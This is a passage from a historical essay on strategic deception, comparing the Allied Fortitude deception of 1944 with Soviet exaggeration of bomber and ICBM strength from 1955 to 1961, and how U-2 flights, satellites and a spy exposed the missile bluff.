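The surviving decrypt of the 9 June message shows that Madrid trusted Garbo enough to pass his opinion to Berlin within hours. Kelly prints a translation in *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* and presents it as evidence that German intelligence had fallen for the deception. But Madrid sent the message before Hitler saw the report, so the Allies could not have learned from it what he would do.

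The Germans had no such check on their own sources. They compared agents' reports with radio intercepts, but the same British planners coordinated both.

### How many divisions?

The German count of Allied divisions in Britain was too high throughout:

| Date | Actual divisions | German count | Excess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943, Operation Cockade | 17 | 51 | 34 | Bacon |
| January 1944 | 37 | 55 | 18 | Tavares |
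| May 1944 | 52 | 79 | 27 | Tavares |

Tavares also gives 44 divisions as available for the invasion, against a German estimate of up to 90, so the totals depend on what one counts. By all of these figures, the proportional error was largest in 1943, before Fortitude began. Fortitude seems to have prolonged an existing overestimate and added to it. Between January and May 1944, the actual force grew by 15 divisions and the German count by 24.

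The inflated total probably mattered less than the false locations. About eight divisions landed on 6 June. The Germans estimated that 79 had been in Britain, which left 71 still to come. The true figure, 52, would have left 44. Most of the Allied army had yet to land in either case, and the reports placing much of it opposite Calais, unlike the total, suggested where it would land.

Figures for the German forces Fortitude held back also vary. MI5 writes that two armored and 19 infantry divisions stayed in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August because the Germans expected an invasion there. Tavares counts only seven divisions that could otherwise have reinforced Normandy. According to Tidewater's summary of Bickell, the Germans expected a second landing until the end of June and discounted it by August, so MI5's period looks too long. The same summary dates Hitler's second release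 of the 1st SS Panzer Division to 17 June and its arrival in Normandy to 25 June. The 116th Panzer Division had to wait until 18 July.

By Müller's count, Germany kept 11 to 13 divisions in Norway from the autumn of 1943 to May 1944. Jodl later told interrogators that 250,000 men had been there, 150,000 of them as insurance against an Allied landing.

### What Fortitude changed

These totals do not show how many divisions would have moved without the deception. Müller argues that historians cannot prove a deception worked by matching it to troop movements, and that they have to find out why the commanders made their decisions. He found that Germany reinforced the Balkans in 1943, while the Allies were pretending to threaten them, mainly because Hitler feared that Italy would collapse or change sides.

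Müller finds that Fortitude North had little effect. Hitler had worried about Norway since a British raid on the Lofoten Islands in March 1941, and he had built up the garrison that year. Many of its soldiers were elderly, unfit for the Russian front or short of equipment. On 19 April 1944 German intelligence judged Allied operations in Scandinavia highly unlikely, and in May the army moved its remaining armored unit from Norway to Denmark. Keitel reportedly told the Allies that Hitler sent two extra divisions in response to the deception's diplomatic side, but Müller found only one that arrived, and it relieved another division. Fortitude North may have helped to discourage a larger withdrawal, but it was not the reason Germany had 250,000 men in Norway.

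The dispute over how much the Calais deception mattered is harder to settle. Maxmin (2016), in *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*, sides with historians such as Michael Howard and Ben Macintyre, who consider it vital to the invasion. He also presents Mary Barbier's opposing case that its effect was minimal. She argues that the Germans already expected the landing at Calais when Fortitude began, that their generals' quarrels over where to put the reserves left Normandy unprepared, and that Allied air power prevented an effective counterattack. In her view, the invasion would have succeeded without the deception.

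Barbier's first point is certainly right. Calais offered the shortest sea crossing and the shortest route to Germany's industrial heartland, and the Germans had launching sites for their new V-weapons in the area. Hitler could treat even a correct warning as support for his belief that the main invasion would come there. On 31 May an agent in Lisbon, known as Ostro, forecast the invasion correctly, apparently by guesswork. According to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, Hitler remarked on 6 June that such an accurate report only confirmed his opinion that this was not yet the real invasion.

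Fortitude South also failed to stop the Germans from reinforcing Normandy before the landing. In May, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel moved the 21st Panzer Division to Caen, just behind what would become the British beaches, and the 91st Airlanding Division to the Cotentin peninsula, near the American ones.

But an existing belief doesn't explain why the Germans kept waiting for a second landing after the first had succeeded. On 8 June the high command was already sending its armor to Normandy, but then it stopped the 1st SS. At least some of the evidence Müller asks for exists in this case. Hitler read a report, and within hours an order followed that cited new information. MI5 also credits the deception with Rundstedt's refusal to let Rommel bring divisions from the Pas de Calais. This claim is less certain, since Barbier treats the generals' disagreements as a separate cause.

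The halt had a limited effect because the Allied bombing that Barbier stresses would have slowed the 1st SS anyway. The division took eight days to reach Normandy after its second release. If it had kept moving on 9 June at the same pace, it would have arrived around 17 June, eleven days after the landing. The Allies had a firm foothold by then, so Fortitude probably did not save the beaches. It made the following weeks easier for the Allies by keeping away the 1st SS for about a week and the 116th for more than a month, along with infantry that might have replaced exhausted German units. The bombing also supported the deception, because the Germans could mistake attacks on the Seine bridges, which were meant to cut Normandy off, for preparation for a landing at Calais.

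### A deception without a demand

Fortitude was battlefield deception, not coercion. The Allies demanded nothing from Germany, and Hitler could believe everything he was told about FUSAG and still intend to defeat it. The Allies also had a real army to land if the Germans discovered the deception, although discovery could have endangered the landing, because Germans who knew that agents had lied about Calais would have paid more attention to Normandy. Fortitude had to last only weeks, until the Allies were strong enough in France. By August the Germans no longer expected a second landing, but the Allies no longer needed the deception.

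Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, doubted that large feints were worthwhile because they tied up troops that a commander needed elsewhere. Starkey's planners faced that problem when they had to borrow bombers and ask for battleships. Fortitude's planners avoided most of it by using units that were waiting to fight anyway or did not exist.

Bacon lists seven conditions for the success of Allied deception in general: control of the main channels of information, good intelligence on the enemy's reactions, central direction at a high level, sound technique, a clear military purpose, secrecy and enough time. Starkey had some of these too, including double agents. The comparison suggests that a false order of battle also needs the following if it is to last:

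- **A real force to build on.** The Germans could identify many of FUSAG's divisions as genuine, and an invasion was plainly coming.
- **A story the target already finds likely.** Few German commanders needed persuading about Calais in 1944, but most did not expect any invasion of western Europe in 1943.
- **Replacements for units that turn up elsewhere.** Once a division was fighting in Normandy, it could no longer threaten Calais.
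- **Analysts with reasons to accept the evidence.**

The last of these was largely outside Allied control. CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* treats Colonel Alexis von Roenne, whose office estimated Allied strength in the west, as a case of self-deception as well as deception. One explanation, which Tidewater repeats without a source, is that his staff doubled their figures because they expected a rival agency to halve them before they reached Hitler, who kept moving troops from the west to Russia. If so, the staff had the same incentive to exaggerate as the French generals of 1936, and they could use the notional divisions to support their inflated figures.

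Garbo's German controllers had a similar interest in believing him. They should have been suspicious when he transmitted from London for two hours without being caught. But a passage quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* describes German intelligence officers in cities like Madrid and Lisbon who falsified their expenses and felt they justified their jobs as long as they supplied some information. In late July 1944, his controllers told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

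## Weapons nobody could count: Soviet bomber and missile claims, 1955–1961

In July 1955 the Soviet air force apparently made its bomber fleet look larger by flying the same planes past spectators more than once. The M-4, known in the West as the Bison, was a four-engine jet that seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a chapter of CIA history published by the agency, says that ten Bisons circled the reviewing stand on Moscow's Aviation Day in changing formations and looked like at least 20. Mihalka instead describes 29 planes passing in three flights, when only ten were operational. Both accounts may describe the same trick, since ten planes passing three times, with one missing from one pass, would make 29. The date is slightly uncertain because the CIA chapter calls the event a May Day display in one place.

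American analysts assumed that some bombers were always under repair, so 20 in the air could mean 40 in all. In 1954 they had expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959, but they now quickly raised their forecasts. The US intelligence agencies explained the reasoning in March 1956 in a National Intelligence Estimate, their agreed written judgment, which the CIA volume reprints. They expected Soviet leaders to want the ability to destroy American nuclear forces and, because missiles would not be ready in time, to put a substantial effort into bombers. They also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead. The Soviets did so, building fewer than 100 Bisons, and by 1958 the forecasts had fallen close to the true level.

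Soviet leaders hardly tried to exploit this "bomber gap". When General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, visited in 1956, his hosts flew only seven heavy bombers and showed him older factories that were not producing combat aircraft. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, told the visitors, "We do not want to boast about our offensive weapons". This was nearly the opposite of how the Germans had treated General Vuillemin in 1938, when they showed him their air force at full strength. Mihalka thinks the 1955 flypast may not have reflected Soviet policy as a whole. Soviet leaders were already emphasizing rockets.

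### From Suez to Sputnik

In the autumn of 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent the British and French prime ministers nearly identical letters. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) describes these as warnings to back off or risk attack by a stronger state with "all means of modern destructive weapons". An analyst at the US National Security Agency recalls in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the Soviet missile then entering service had a range of 650 nautical miles and could not reach England. Its successor had the range but had not yet flown. Soviet medium bombers could have carried nuclear weapons to Britain, so only the rocket threat was a bluff about capability.

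Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, soon had a real achievement to talk about. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS reported a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from the Soviet Union. *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) presented it as the result of planned scientific research. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev then declared, "We now have all the rockets we need". Time reported that he told Henry Shapiro of United Press in an interview that Soviet missiles could not be stopped. If Americans doubted this, he said, the two countries could hold a peaceful rocket contest, like a rifle-shooting match.

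The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM but had none ready for war. Late that year, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 by 1960, while the US Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

### "Serial production"

In November 1958 Khrushchev began to speak of ICBMs in production. The Press' *Production Of Rockets* (1959) reported that he told a party congress on 27 January 1959 that production had started, and on 5 February he said the country had organized it on a "serial" basis. Some American translations used "mass production" instead. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign radio for the US government, traces a further change from "serial" to "volume" production.

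Khrushchev's claim of series production may have been true, but it did not have to mean many missiles. A footnote in the CIA's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, dates the start of series production from the completion of the first missile in a planned run, so a factory that had finished only one could be in series production. His listeners naturally imagined large numbers. At the same congress, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, by then defense minister, thanked those who had equipped the armed forces with ICBMs, although the first one did not go on combat duty until January 1960.

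The boldest claims came around the end of 1959. In November Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe all its probable opponents from the face of the earth, and he said much the same in January. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When Allen Dulles, the CIA director, offered lower figures, the Soviets dismissed them in a statement that Mihalka quotes: "How many rockets do we have? Enough!"

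The forces behind these claims were tiny, though accounts count them differently. Craig and Radchenko give about a dozen ICBMs at the turn of 1960, while the Arms Control Association counts two deployed by the end of that year. A CIA history in Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, counts launchers, and compares them with what American intelligence forecast in an estimate adopted in February 1960:

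| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a forecast. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy favored a figure of 200 launchers, Dulles 400, and the Air Force 700.

Khrushchev could be more modest in private. A CIA study records him telling an American visitor in autumn 1958 that the Soviet Union had kept up in the arms race and was "in some ways" ahead. Another visitor that month came away thinking that Khrushchev did not believe he had broken the military stalemate.

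### Why Americans believed the claims

In Fearon's model, a boast that involves no risk or sacrifice for the speaker should persuade nobody. Khrushchev's boasts persuaded people because the Soviet missile tests were real, and a country without a powerful rocket could not have put a satellite in orbit. Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers could build such a rocket, but American analysts still had to guess how many they had built.

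Analysts guessed wrong partly because the rocket, which Americans called the SS-6, worked better as a space launcher than as a weapon. It used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous launch facilities. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for smaller successors. The analysts saw the tests continuing and reasonably assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. The CIA history in Bird and Bird calls their ignorance of this decision the major flaw in the forecast.

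The Soviet Union was also so closed that failing to find missiles proved little. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, Western intelligence had no well-placed agents in the missile program for most of the 1950s, and American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the territory. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, who ought to have left many traces. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence.

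Malinovsky encouraged this view by claiming that launch positions were easy to camouflage or even hide. That was hardly true of the SS-6, but it offered an explanation for the missing sites. In a footnote to the CIA estimate of August 1960, the US Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that colleagues who rejected it as insufficient were overestimating the Soviet force. He was right, but he still thought it prudent to plan as if the first missiles were ready.

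CIA estimates relied partly on Soviet statements where evidence was missing. Two CIA papers of 1959 treated mass production as a fact. That November, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1959) stated that the intelligence agencies did not know whether series production had begun and had no evidence of operational launch sites. It still argued that there had been ample time to start production, "as implied by Soviet claims", and advised planners to assume that about ten ICBMs would be ready by 1 January 1960.

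The analysts corrected some of their errors. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. In *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), recorded for War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, the former CIA analyst recalls that long pauses and some failures in testing convinced the agency by late 1959 that the Soviets were not running a crash program. The agencies so forecast a slower buildup, but their forecasts were still many times too high.

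Some Americans also had reasons to prefer the high figures. The Air Force, which ran the bomber force and most of the ICBM program, could expect more money if the Soviet threat looked larger. Democrats could blame President Eisenhower for falling behind. In October 1960 their presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy, said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". The estimates helped him because, until January 1960, the figures given to Congress had described what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would build.

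Self-interest can't explain the whole error. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had, if anything, a reason to keep the Soviet figure low. They still forecast 200 launchers for mid-1963, more than twice the true number.

### What the Suez letters won

Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November 1956, the day after Bulganin's letters, and France went along. Craig and Radchenko hold that the Suez campaign failed for reasons that had nothing to do with Khrushchev, but the timing helps explain why he thought the threat had worked.

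The United States had much more leverage over Britain than the Soviet Union did. Investors were selling pounds, British reserves were falling, and Washington would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund while the fighting went on. This pressure was already hurting Britain, unlike Bulganin's rocket threat, and the United States could keep it up without risking a war. The British government also faced opposition at home and at the United Nations. Britain would very probably have had to stop fighting even without the Soviet letter.

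The letters may have had a small military effect. Years later, a Royal Air Force intelligence officer told the NSA analyst that two of four squadrons in the eastern Mediterranean had flown back to England because of the threat. Even if this second-hand recollection is accurate, it does not show that the threat influenced the cabinet.

Like the CIA after Guatemala, Khrushchev took a doubtful success as a model. He kept citing Suez as a success and was upset that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did not seem to believe it. In April 1959 he wrote to Nasser to complain about this and to offer help with missiles fired from Soviet territory.

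Boasting to allies was also dangerous. On 31 July 1958 Khrushchev told Mao Zedong that with the new missile "we also hold America by the throat". Three weeks later, without consulting him, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, which had American protection. Craig and Radchenko think Mao was testing Khrushchev's words. Khrushchev felt he had to publicly promise nuclear retaliation if the United States used nuclear weapons against China, although he had no ICBM in service. His exaggerations had helped leave him exposed to the decisions of an ally who talked lightly about nuclear war. The next year he broke an earlier promise to give China a prototype bomb.

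### Berlin, 1958 and 1961

Khrushchev made his most serious demand over West Berlin, where American, British and French troops were stationed deep inside East Germany. On 27 November 1958 he gave them six months to leave, or he would give the East German government control of the routes into the city, which it might close. He put the chance of general war at about 5 percent and argued that the Americans would not risk hundreds of millions of lives for a city of 2.5 million.

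Much of the force behind this demand was real. Soviet troops surrounded the city, and by 1959 American intelligence believed that missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles could hit most important targets in Europe. Khrushchev mainly exaggerated his ability to strike the United States. His general staff had told him that destroying the country would take 300 ICBMs, but he thought a few would be enough because Eisenhower would consider the loss of even one city too much. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

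Khrushchev was also bluffing about his resolve. Craig and Radchenko show that he had concluded by early 1956 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and a 5 percent risk of one bothered him. In January 1959 he sent his colleague Anastas Mikoyan to assure Washington that the demand over Berlin was not an ultimatum. In February he told the Soviet leadership that he could accept some Western troops in the city, and told Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that the deadline had no particular significance. The deadline passed on 27 May with the troops still there.

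The CIA history in Bird and Bird credits NATO's united refusal, while Craig and Radchenko stress Khrushchev's fear of war. The two explanations are compatible, since he would have had less reason to fear war if the allies had looked ready to leave.

Khrushchev did get an invitation to visit the United States in September 1959 and agreement on a summit, which he valued as recognition that the two powers were equals. This is probably the best evidence that the missile claims won something. But Sputnik, the hydrogen bombs and the pressure on Berlin were real, and Eisenhower might well have invited him without the claims about missile stockpiles.

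Khrushchev also used missiles to argue for saving money. In December 1959 he proposed cutting the armed forces by 1 million to 1.5 million men, arguing that nuclear weapons could deter any attack and that the economy needed the funds. His colleagues raised no objection. He thought the small real force was already enough to deter an attack, so the plan did not depend entirely on the bluff, though American belief in a larger force would have made the plan seem safer.

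In June 1961 Khrushchev met Kennedy, now president, in Vienna and renewed his ultimatum on Berlin. An American estimate that month put Soviet strength at 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, when the true figure was four. Officials in the new administration had been playing down talk of a missile gap since February, but a Soviet force smaller than America's could still do great damage. According to the CIA estimate of August 1960, even the number of missiles in the Army and Navy's low forecast would be enough for the Soviet Union to devastate the main American cities sometime in 1961. Washington still refused to leave Berlin, even though it credited Khrushchev with at least twelve times as many launchers as he had and believed they could soon do terrible damage.

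Kennedy's refusal is the strongest evidence that the inflated missile force had little coercive value. His refusal makes sense if he doubted that Khrushchev would start a war in which American weapons would destroy the Soviet Union. A larger Soviet arsenal, real or imagined, did not remove that doubt. The demand was also large, and giving in would have created the reputation problem that *Goliath's Curse* describes.

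Khrushchev's immediate problem was that skilled workers were leaving East Germany through West Berlin. On 13 August 1961 the East Germans began closing the border, and the Wall that followed stopped the exodus. Communist forces already controlled the ground it stood on, so Khrushchev did not need to exaggerate his ICBM force to build it. Fear of nuclear war may have discouraged the West from tearing it down, but the Western troops stayed, and Khrushchev never signed the treaty with East Germany he had threatened. In September, CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) used better evidence from satellites and other sources to cut the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25.

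### Deception or self-deception?

Horelick and Rush treat the missile claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West and use strategic weapons for political purposes. The sequence of claims supports this interpretation. Soviet leaders first announced a test, then production, then delivery to the armed forces, and finally a stockpile large enough to destroy any enemy. They made these claims over several years, which is hard to attribute to one speaker's impulsive boasting.

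In 1980, the congressman Les Aspin and the analyst William Lee separately suggested that Soviet leaders spoke out of pride, not to deceive, because their strategic forces were growing and included many medium-range missiles. Mihalka answers that the speeches clearly emphasized intercontinental rockets. He is right about the production claims, which named ICBMs, but some of the vaguer threats could have referred to either kind.

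Mihalka sees the episode as part of a longer pattern in which the Soviet Union feigned strength when it was weak and parity when it was strong. Exaggeration could provoke enemies to arm, as Germany had found in the 1930s, so a state that had caught up would do better to seem equal. The late 1950s fit the first half of this pattern fairly well, apart from Twining's modest tour. The evidence for the second half comes from the years after 1968, when the Soviet missile force had grown very large.

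The pattern has exceptions, because the Soviet Union sometimes claimed only parity when it was weak. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed only "no less force" than the United States had, and in January 1962 Malinovsky called the two sides equal although the Soviet Union was still far behind. Testing a rule that predicts exaggeration at some times and understatement at others also requires an independent way to tell when Soviet leaders felt strong. Mihalka admits that little evidence directly ties Soviet statements and deployments to a program of deception, and he infers the program from what the Soviets said and built.

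The lack of dummy missiles is also a problem for Mihalka's account. Soviet military writers recommended dummies, and a few might have given American photo interpreters something to find, but the U-2 flights found none. Mihalka suggests that Soviet leaders thought the Americans could not photograph deep inside the country, or that word of the deception never reached the local commanders who would have had to build the dummies. There may also have been no coordinated plan, and Khrushchev may have found that speeches were enough.

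Soviet claims were effective partly because Americans supplied the numbers. Soviet leaders gave no totals, so every figure from 35 to 700 came from Washington. Bird and Bird list biased analysis among the causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, deceptive announcements and the real tests. Mihalka distrusts talk of self-deception because it can excuse any Soviet behavior that looks deceptive, and he points out that one of the easier ways to deceive a target is to reinforce what it already believes. The CIA papers of 1959 support him, since they present a Soviet claim about production as fact. But that claim didn't specify the number of missiles, and the largest errors were in American estimates of that number. Khrushchev did deceive the Americans, but they produced most of the exaggeration themselves.

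Khrushchev does not seem to have recognized his own part in creating the American belief in a massive Soviet lead. Craig and Radchenko describe his alarm when American columnists and politicians wrote of this lead, which he knew did not exist. He suspected that the journalists were writing what their government thought, and took the stories as a sign that hostile forces were at work in Washington.

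## How bluffs were exposed, and what followed

Khrushchev's missile claims went largely unrefuted for four years, from the first Soviet ICBM test in August 1957 to September 1961. To expose the exaggeration, American analysts had to show that there were hardly any missile bases, which meant looking almost everywhere a base could be. Bird and Bird describe this as having to prove a negative.

### What the U-2 missed

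Until August 1960 the Americans' best tool was the U-2 spy plane. A panel of outside experts called its photographs "the only reliable means for locating Soviet missile sites" in CIA's *Annex to the Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel* (1959) and asked for early flights along the railways of the northern Urals. But every flight violated Soviet airspace, and Moscow complained. Eisenhower, who hoped for an arms control agreement, stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy.

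CIA's *Visual-Talent Coverage of the USSR in Relation to Soviet ICBM Deployment* (1960) gives the area that U-2s had usefully photographed between January 1959 and June 1960:

| Area | Share photographed |
|---|---|
| All Soviet territory | 7.5% |
| Terrain suitable for ICBM bases | 13.6% |
| Eight areas chosen for priority search | 3.6% |
| Railways in those eight areas | 8.5% |

The planes had photographed nothing useful in five of the eight priority areas. Railways mattered because analysts believed the Soviet ICBM system depended heavily on them. Western travelers had ridden about a third of the Soviet rail network, but the analysts assumed these travelers had a useful view along only a fifth of that distance. Darkness, trees and the speed of the train limited what they could see, and security men harassed foreigners near sensitive places.

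The failure to find bases was weak evidence that there were none. If the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes scattered at random over the suitable terrain, the chance that the flights missed all ten would be roughly 23 percent (0.864^10). If all ten were in the priority areas, the chance would be about 69 percent. So the Air Force could reasonably argue in 1960 that the missiles were there and nobody had looked in the right place.

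On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off to photograph several of the most likely ICBM sites, including Plesetsk, 600 miles north of Moscow, and Yurya. A Soviet missile brought down his U-2 more than four hours into the flight, and Eisenhower ended the overflights. According to Schultz (2012) in *Why Gambit and Hexagon?*, the sun was high enough to photograph these northern sites only between May and July, so a failed mission meant waiting another year. Plesetsk and Yurya both turned out to be ICBM sites. If Powers had returned, the Americans might have corrected their forecasts before the presidential election.

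### Ninety-five suspected sites

The working group that confirmed only the Tyuratam test range in April 1960 had first struggled to get the evidence. The Air Force had briefed the heads of the intelligence agencies on its list of suspected bases but had not given the data to the interagency missile committee. The committee's chairman, Air Force Colonel Earl McFarland, had to demand the list from his own service.

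Of about 95 locations, the group rated one confirmed, none probable, four possible (including Plesetsk) and twelve undetermined. It considered the other 78 or so doubtful or ruled them out.

A second group then reviewed the evidence again, covering about six locations a day. Its member from the National Security Agency, whose recollections NSA published, thought the group's report could have shown Kennedy, around the time of his inauguration, that there was no missile gap. That overstates what the report established, because the agencies still credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers the following June. The two groups had shown that the Air Force had poor evidence for particular bases, but they could not rule out bases in places that nobody had photographed.

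### Satellites, an explosion and a spy

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, succeeded in August 1960 on its fourteenth attempt. That one mission returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and the first ones contained no direct evidence about ICBM bases. A mission in December covered Plesetsk, and analysts identified two ICBM complexes in better photographs from June and July 1961. By then they also knew what to look for, because the newer launch pads at Tyuratam closely resembled those in the field.

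American analysts got another clue when a new type of ICBM exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam on 24 October 1960. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the rocket forces, had died in an air crash. But the analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam, then three months without launches, and gradually worked out what had happened. Tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was developing a successor to the SS-6, which made a wide deployment of the SS-6 look less likely.

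Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence supplied the most direct testimony. He first met his British and American handlers in April 1961, and in a report dated 16 May he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression that the Soviet Union had a tremendous ICBM program, when the program was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the party could direct the whole economy to the task. In response, Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's main missile analysts, recognized that after three years of urgent collection the evidence for Soviet deployment "really hadn't been much".

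The CIA had to consider that Penkovsky, a single source, might be mistaken or a plant. Analysts could check his claim against satellite photographs, and the claim gave them a reason to take seriously the photographs that showed nothing.

### Two estimates in one summer

The agencies issued CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) on 7 June, three weeks after Penkovsky's report. They had reasonably good evidence for only two to four launch complexes, and the Army and Navy considered even that evidence tenuous. The agreed figure of 50 to 100 launchers implied 10 to 15 complexes, so most of the estimated force was an allowance for undetected missiles. The analysts based the figure mainly on their sense of the program's pace and their judgment of how much they had probably missed.

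| Forecast of ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, agreed | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June, State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June, Army and Navy | A few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June, Air Force | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September, agreed | 10–25 (in September) | No figure | 75–125 |
| September, Air Force | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Actual | 4 | 38 | 91 |

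In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Fred Kaplan, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear strategy, suggests another reason for the slow retreat. Nearly everyone in American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. A dozen missiles could not do that, so analysts who accepted that number also had to rethink what the Soviets were trying to achieve.

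On 6 September the CIA's acting director warned the White House that the June figure was probably too high. Cabell (1961) added in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that Soviet leaders were therefore probably conducting foreign policy "from a position of less strength" than they had implied. In the formal estimate of 21 September, according to the CIA, the agencies reported good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBM bases were most likely. If ten finished complexes had existed, the chance that all of them lay in the rest was about one in a thousand.

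The agencies now listed five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected. Their new forecast for 1963 turned out to be right. The Air Force dissented again, but it had cut its own figure for mid-1961 by more than half.

The same photographs confirmed another Soviet threat. The agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. That was about as many as they had believed in June, so London and Paris were in as much danger as before.

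### Why Eisenhower kept quiet

A government that discovers a bluff can keep the discovery secret. It can then refuse demands with more confidence and keep watching its opponent, which continues to rely on a threat that no longer works. But the government's allies and voters still believe the false claim, and they may insist on concessions or on spending to meet a danger that does not exist. Announcing the discovery corrects them, but it could also show the opponent where to hide things or give it a reason to build the real weapons.

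Eisenhower stayed silent for security reasons, as Weapons and Warfare says, but its claim that he knew from the U-2 that Khrushchev was lying goes too far. The U-2 had photographed only 3.6 percent of the priority areas, which gave him grounds for doubt but no proof. If he had published the pictures, critics could have asked about the other 96 percent.

The silence hurt him at home. On 29 January 1960 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, defended a lower forecast at a joint hearing of two Senate committees. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired both, asked why the yardstick for the threat had changed. When Dulles said he didn't know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch, Senator Stuart Symington asked whether he really did not know or did not want to say. Dulles answered that information about failures came from highly sensitive sources. Although the transcript was top secret, he was still protecting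 them. Skeptical senators must have found it hard to tell whether he was withholding evidence or had none.

Secrecy kept less from Moscow, which had been complaining about the flights and also had a spy in Washington. John Prados, a historian on the JFK Library panel, said that William Whalen, an Army colonel working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had access to the American estimates, and that Khrushchev therefore knew what his opponents believed. If so, Khrushchev could check whether his deception was working, much as the British did with Enigma decrypts in 1944. Prados may overstate how much reached Khrushchev, who seems to have been surprised by American talk of a Soviet lead.

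### The speech at Hot Springs

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, recalled in a conversation published by WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the missile gap was in America's favor. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just campaigned on the opposite claim. No reliable count of Soviet missiles existed yet, so McNamara's remark made more sense as a judgment about the two arsenals as a whole, including bombers.

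By October Kennedy had the September estimate and faced a crisis over Berlin. On the 21st Gilpatric spoke to a group of business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that Kennedy had read the speech in advance, the national security adviser had written parts of it, and the secretary of state had made changes. They wanted to convince Moscow that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

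Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes Gilpatric telling his audience that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts on trust. In the long excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he lists American forces, including 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He gave no figure for Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites.

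Gilpatric could leave out the proof because Khrushchev already knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and a confident American statement was enough to suggest that Washington knew too. The allies could not check the figures this way, but when Gilpatric went to Europe straight afterwards, he found that the published figures made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defense ministers easier.

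The speech's effect on Berlin is harder to establish. Khrushchev had dropped his latest deadline for a German peace treaty on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, but it had announced the test before the speech. The speech may have made Khrushchev less willing to set a new deadline, though he already had strong reasons for caution.

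The speech may also have frightened him. Timothy Naftali, a historian who has worked with Soviet records, told the JFK Library audience that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and bluffed partly to discourage one. If the United States could count the few unprotected Soviet missile bases, it could also target them. The speech could therefore reassure Europeans while also seeming to warn Moscow that the Soviet force might not survive the first hour of a war.

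### Real missiles in place of imaginary ones

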